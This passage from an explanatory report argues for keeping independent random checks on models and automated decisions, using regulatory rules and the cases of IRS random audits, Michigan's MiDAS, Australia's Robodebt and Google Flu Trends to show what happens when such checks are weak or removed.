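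A legal minimum for checks is harder to remove. The 10% rule for negative cervical smears protects the budget for checks, whereas the US tax authority's random audits have shrunk. But 10% of a small laboratory's cases gives it little information, so the minimum should set a number of cases as well as a percentage. It also has to specify how to choose them.

Outside auditors help only if the organisation they check doesn't control them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a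 factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### What current rules require

General rules on AI and models mostly call for performance monitoring without requiring an independent measurement. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, surveys unsolved problems in monitoring, including missing ground truth and the lack of agreed standards for what to monitor, but sets no rules.

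Article 72 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a way of monitoring those systems after sale, in proportion to the risk. But it doesn't require a random sample or a reference measurement, and the providers responsible for the monitoring have an interest in a good result.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk were, so the article probably has little practical effect until the new dates. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their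 design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The US rule on automated property valuations comes closest to requiring an independent check. It covers models that estimate what a home is worth, often in place of an appraiser. Mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages for investors must have controls that include "random sample testing and reviews". FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator, lists the rule as effective from 1 October 2025. The FDIC, another of the agencies responsible, explains that the requirement comes from a statute. Regulators therefore can't drop it on their own.

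Each institution still decides how to carry it out, according to National Mortgage News. The rule sets no sample size and doesn't specify what to compare the estimates with. Sale prices are an obvious choice for home purchases, but a refinance doesn't produce one. A lender that wanted a real check would have an appraiser value a random selection of homes without seeing the model's estimates.

In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' models with a less demanding version. It still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that it drops the detailed discussion of parallel outcomes analysis, early warning measures and cases where staff override a model. It also puts less weight on separating the people who validate models from those who build them. Supervisors won't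 criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also doesn't recommend that banks find out whether refused borrowers would have repaid.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's November 2026 framework mainly covers those systems, but it is written for examiners. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

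Some narrower rules are much stricter, such as the US requirement to check emissions software against a physical measurement every year. An organisation not covered by such a rule can put similar terms in its contract with the model's vendor, specifying the reference method, the number of cases, who selects them and what happens after a failure.

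## Cases in which the check was removed

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audited tax returns at random for decades and used the results to build the formula that chose more than half of its other audits of individuals. In 1995 it suspended the random audits because of their cost and the burden on taxpayers. It later resumed them and then cut them back. Its records therefore show some of what happens when an organisation stops checking a model.

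### How the IRS learned which returns to audit

Since 1969 the IRS has used a model called DIF (for "discriminant function") to score tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. It audits returns that the model flags with high scores. The IRS built the model using random audits in which examiners checked every line of a return.

The score worked well. The share of tax audits that left the tax owed unchanged fell from over 46% in 1969 to about 15% in 1992, according to *Tax Administration* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

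The IRS used to update the formula for individuals about every three years. Its last random audits under this programme covered about 50,000 individual returns for 1988. The next round was to cover more than 150,000 returns for 1994, including those of small companies and partnerships. Members of Congress, taxpayer groups and tax preparers objected, and in October 1995 the IRS postponed the audits indefinitely.

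GAO warned six months later that the formula would probably get worse as tax law and taxpayers' behaviour changed. The IRS would then audit more people who had paid the right tax. Its officials thought this might begin by 1998. GAO also costed some smaller versions of the plan:

| Plan | Returns | Staff cost | Revenue lost by not auditing more suspicious returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 152,534 | $558 million | $1,452 million |
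| Less precise estimates | 92,423 | $309 million | $805 million |
| Leave out nearly all returns that look correct | 58,297 | $184 million | $479 million |
| Corporations and sole proprietors only | 33,388 | $153 million | $397 million |

The third plan kept 2% of the returns that looked correct, to check whether they were actually correct. The cheapest option was to rely on ordinary audits, but IRS officials said they couldn't use the results to update the formula because the audited returns weren't chosen at random.

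### What happened to the no-change rate

The no-change rate did rise. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) supplies the later figures in this table.

| Audits | No-change rate |
|---|---|
| 1992 | about 15% |
| Returns filed in 1994 | about 19% |
| Returns for 1998 | 24% |
| Returns filed in 2005 (IRS projection) | 27% |

Bennett notes in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, an IRS paper, that the agency began using an updated formula in January 1993. Unless the two GAO reports counted audits differently, the rate therefore rose from 15% to 19% just after an update, which an ageing formula doesn't easily explain.

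The rise from 19% to 24% is better evidence, because the formula stayed the same, but the IRS was changing. GAO's *IRS Audit Rates* reports that the share of individuals audited fell by about 70% between 1996 and 2000, and that the number of auditors working on individual returns fell by more than half. Fewer audits should have lowered the no-change rate, since the IRS could concentrate on the highest-scoring returns. Losing experienced auditors could have raised it, if those who remained found fewer errors. GAO's warning was probably right, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from the old formula.

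Without random audits, the IRS couldn't measure how much tax was going unpaid on the returns that scored low. It could still see the no-change rate rising, much as the water utility can see how many of its flags a culture confirms.

Audit selection can be poor without recent random audits, as partnerships show. In 1996 the latest random audits of partnerships covered returns filed in 1982, and the IRS considered the data too old to use for scoring. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reports that 44% of partnership audits for 2014 returns and 47% for 2021 returns ended with no change to the return (TIGTA, 2026). That is about the rate for individuals before the IRS began scoring their returns, although partnership returns are also harder to audit.

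A newer model for choosing which large partnerships to audit has had a poor start. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that 33 of the first 36 completed audits (92%) changed nothing. Another 43 were still open at the end of 2025. Audits that find nothing probably finish sooner, so the final share that change nothing should be lower, but it would still be 42% even if all 43 open audits found errors.

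### What the 2001 audits found

Bennett writes that the IRS tried three times in the 1990s to run another round of random audits, but each time failed to win enough support from Congress and others. In 2000 it set up the National Research Program, which sampled about 46,000 individual returns for 2001. Based only on the errors examiners detected, taxpayers had reported 92.4% of the tax they owed, compared with 93.2% in 1988. At 2001 levels of tax, the difference was about $8 billion a year.

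The IRS had also changed its method, which makes even this modest decline uncertain. Examiners now checked returns against other records first and audited only the items they couldn't confirm. To compare the methods, the IRS did full audits of the old kind on a small separate sample. The new method appeared to find more unpaid tax, enough to lower the measured reporting rate by slightly more than two percentage points. That is more than twice the apparent decline since 1988, so if the difference was real, compliance may have improved.

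Bennett calls the result counterintuitive and suggests that the small sample or incorrect weighting might explain it. The IRS assumed for the time being that the two methods were equivalent. After 13 years without random audits, it still couldn't be sure whether compliance had gone up or down.

The IRS used the new data to update its formula, and began scoring returns with the updated version in January 2006. Until then it had relied on audits of 1988 returns. The delay was almost entirely due to the lack of new random audits. The agency knew the formula was ageing, and GAO had said so publicly, but nobody could update it properly without them.

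### A smaller sample, chosen with help from AI

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows how the sample has shrunk since then:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 45,000 | Traditional |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Traditional |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Traditional, limited to cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | Traditional |
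| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half AI-informed |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-informed |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI-informed |

The 2006 drop was less serious than it looks, because the IRS started combining three years of audits into one estimate. The 2016 cut was a real loss, and the agency blamed it on declining resources.

The IRS traditionally sorted returns by features such as income and self-employment, then drew a random sample from each group. It now also uses AI models to predict how likely each return is to be wrong and by how much, and draws two samples based on these predictions.

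The general sample is a stratified sample of 1,500 returns. The IRS groups returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then draws at random from each group. Every return has some chance of selection, so the IRS can weight the results to estimate errors across the whole population.

The high-risk sample has 2,500 returns, which the IRS chooses from the remaining returns because the models predict a large change in tax. It should be useful for studying evasion by people with high incomes and for improving the models. It can't provide an estimate for all taxpayers on its own, because it leaves out most of the returns the models classify as low-risk.

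The general sample may include too few of the returns that the model ranks as low priority. Suppose one such group contains 75 million returns and gets 300 audits. If a new kind of evasion affects 0.5% of the group, or 375,000 returns, the audits have a 22% chance of missing all of them. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Smaller groups of taxpayers are also harder to study with the new sample. The old sample usually included more than 2,500 people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and the new one has included fewer than 500 a year. If 40% of claims contained an error, a simple random sample of 2,500 would measure that share to within about 2 percentage points, and one of 500 to within about 4.

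The IRS ran the two methods side by side for 2019 returns but stopped using the traditional method before it had the results. Officials told GAO in 2024 that they had kept the ability to bring it back.

The IRS plans to judge the new method partly by its no-change rate and by how much extra tax the audits find. These are good tests of a system for catching tax evaders but poor tests of a measurement, because an audit that confirms a correct return is as informative about the overall rate as one that finds an error. The IRS also plans to compare the predicted number of no-change audits with the actual number, which is a better test. By May 2025, it had paused its work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities, according to the updates published with GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024).

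### Income that examiners miss

Even a full audit doesn't find all the unreported income. The IRS tries to correct for this by comparing examiners. Suppose a typical examiner finds $600 of unpaid tax per return, and the best examiner finds $1,000 on similar returns. The IRS assumes that the typical examiner missed $400 and adds it to the estimate.

For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised estimated underreporting of individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion. Almost half of the $278 billion is therefore tax that no examiner found on the audited returns.

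The adjusted estimate will be too low if even the best examiner misses another $300 per return, and too high if that examiner wrongly rejects $200 of legitimate claims.

A pilot study suggests that some kinds of evasion escape the usual examiners. The IRS had two teams review the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The possible problems found by the team that specialises in very wealthy taxpayers were generally different from those found by the team that normally works on the random audits. The adjustment can't account for problems that nobody on the usual team detects.

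Smaller samples also make it harder to compare examiners. The method generally requires each examiner to audit at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, which is difficult with only about 4,000 returns a year. In July 2025 the IRS said it was developing a new method with outside help.

### The burden on people who paid the right tax

The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, objects that random audits use honest people as "guinea pigs". They may have to pay an accountant, spend days finding documents and endure the stress, though nobody suspects them of anything. The Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* proposes paying people whose audits change nothing. It also suggests considering waiving any tax, interest and penalties that the audits uncover, except in cases of fraud. The proposal appears again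 in the Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025).

The objection is serious, and the 2001 redesign did less to address it than the IRS had hoped. The agency expected to clear about 8,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer, but cleared only about 2,900. It selected 89% of the sample for audits that required an interview.

But stopping random audits also burdens honest people. Suppose the formula selects 200,000 returns a year for ordinary audits. If the no-change rate rises from 19% to 24%, there are 10,000 more audits a year of people whose tax was right, or 30,000 over three years. A random sample of 46,000 returns every three years would include about 24,000 people who had reported the right amount, if 52% of the returns were accurate, the rate found in 2001. The random audits are more demanding, but they affect a similar number of honest people and also measure compliance.

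The Taxpayer Advocate herself says that halting the audits in the 1990s undermined tax administration and probably led to more audits of compliant people. Compensating audited taxpayers looks better than cancelling the audits. A 1995 bill would have given them a credit of up to $3,000. If half of 4,000 audits a year changed nothing and each of those taxpayers received the full credit, the credits would cost $6 million a year.

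### The missing estimate in 2026

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The latest published figure, $696 billion for 2022, is a projection that still relies on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 (IRS, 2024). The IRS adjusts the audit results for changes in what people file, but generally assumes that each kind of taxpayer is as honest as before, so the projection can't show whether people have become more or less honest since 2016.

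An update to the tax gap estimates, covering 2023, was due in autumn 2025. It had still not appeared in September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026), which draws on a *New York Times* investigation. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to focus on the part of the gap that the IRS can address. Bell suspects the administration is hiding a fall in tax collection, but the delay alone doesn't prove that.

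Johnson argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that a review of the methods shouldn't hold up the update. He started the IRS's current research programme, so he has some stake in defending it, but his argument is sound. The 2023 figures would provide a baseline from before the 2025 staff cuts. Without one, it will be harder to tell whether those cuts led people to pay less tax.

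The IRS is using more AI with fewer people to check it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, though part of the increase comes from better record-keeping. Officials in the research division said they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time.

In a 2025 report, TIGTA recommended using the results of completed audits to monitor and refine the models that select returns for audit. This would reveal bad selections sooner, but the IRS would still need random audits to find what the models miss.

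### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which could determine that someone had committed fraud without staff reviewing the case. MiDAS followed fixed rules that were not learned from data. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes created false ones by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost their job could appear to have earned money while claiming benefits.

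The system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, or gave answers that matched certain patterns, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Many people never saw the questions, because the agency had posted them to online accounts they no longer used. Those found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

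Michigan dropped the check in which a person judged whether the claimant had knowingly lied. Fully automated findings continued for almost two years. Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit filed in April 2015, and the agency stopped making findings this way later that year.

The agency then reviewed its decisions from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
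|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row shows that adding a person isn't enough, because the staff's findings were still wrong almost half the time. The staff may have had too little time or information, or may have trusted the system's accusation. The two groups could have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between their error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

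With an error rate this high, a very small audit would have been enough to reveal the problem. An independent reviewer who investigated 100 randomly chosen findings in the first month would have found about 85 to be wrong, with a 95% interval of 77% to 91%. The lack of such a check explains much of the delay at first, but less of it after people began to appeal, because the agency then had evidence from outside the system and was slow to act on it. The errors came from bad design, including the rule that treated silence as evidence of fraud.

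### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016, used similar arithmetic on a much larger scale. Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The government compared these reports with the tax office's records of their annual income. If the totals differed and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

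An invented example shows the mistake. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. But averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have cut each benefit payment by A$450. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights she claimed.

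Staff had previously been expected to look for better evidence, such as payroll records from employers, before they resorted to averaging. Robodebt moved that work to the people accused, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. Its central calculation was a division by 26, and, like MiDAS, it did not use a learned model.

The government kept using averages as sole proof of a debt until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. The immediate reason it stopped was a federal court case brought by Deanna Amato, in which it conceded that her debt was invalid. In 2020 it announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

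Those figures don't give an error rate for the calculation. The government refunded the debts because an average wasn't lawful proof, and it didn't work out from payslips how much each person owed. Some had probably been overpaid. The government acknowledged in early 2017 that about 20% of the people it had contacted owed nothing once they explained the discrepancy, but this leaves out mistakes in the debts of people who didn't reply.

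The missing evidence explains why the scheme produced false debts, but it explains very little about why the scheme lasted so long. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and that year a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that officials had failed to act on such warnings and had sometimes concealed them.

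A random check could still have made those warnings harder to dismiss, because without a measured error rate, ministers could describe each false debt as an exception. Many of the records still existed, unlike the audio that some AI scribes erase. If staff had obtained payroll records for 400 randomly chosen debts, they could have estimated the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points.

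### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a learned model, and people discovered its errors because the measurement it predicted continued. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected that figure from doctors, but took a week or two to publish it. Google tested about 50 million common search terms against past CDC figures and built the model from the 45 that together matched those figures best.

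The model's first serious failure came within months, when it underestimated H1N1, a new strain of flu that spread outside the usual season in spring 2009. Google compared the model's estimates with the CDC's and released a new version that September. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, the new version estimated about twice as much flu as doctors were reporting.

In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and colleagues showed that Google's flu model had overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also found that a simple forecast based on the time of year and CDC figures from a few weeks earlier had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information.

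If the CDC had stopped collecting reports in 2011 because Google's estimates were faster and free, the 2012–13 flu season would have been recorded as about twice as bad as it was. Health officials might have doubted the figure if hospitals weren't unusually busy, but they would have had no comparable measurement to correct it with. The CDC's reports, like Statistics Canada's November crop survey, came too late to replace the forecast, but officials could still use them to check it.

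Anyone could compare Google's estimates with the CDC's figures every week, so missing data can't explain why the overestimates lasted about two years. Google revised the model after the 2012–13 season and began feeding recent CDC figures into it in 2014. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, while the CDC continued to collect reports from doctors.
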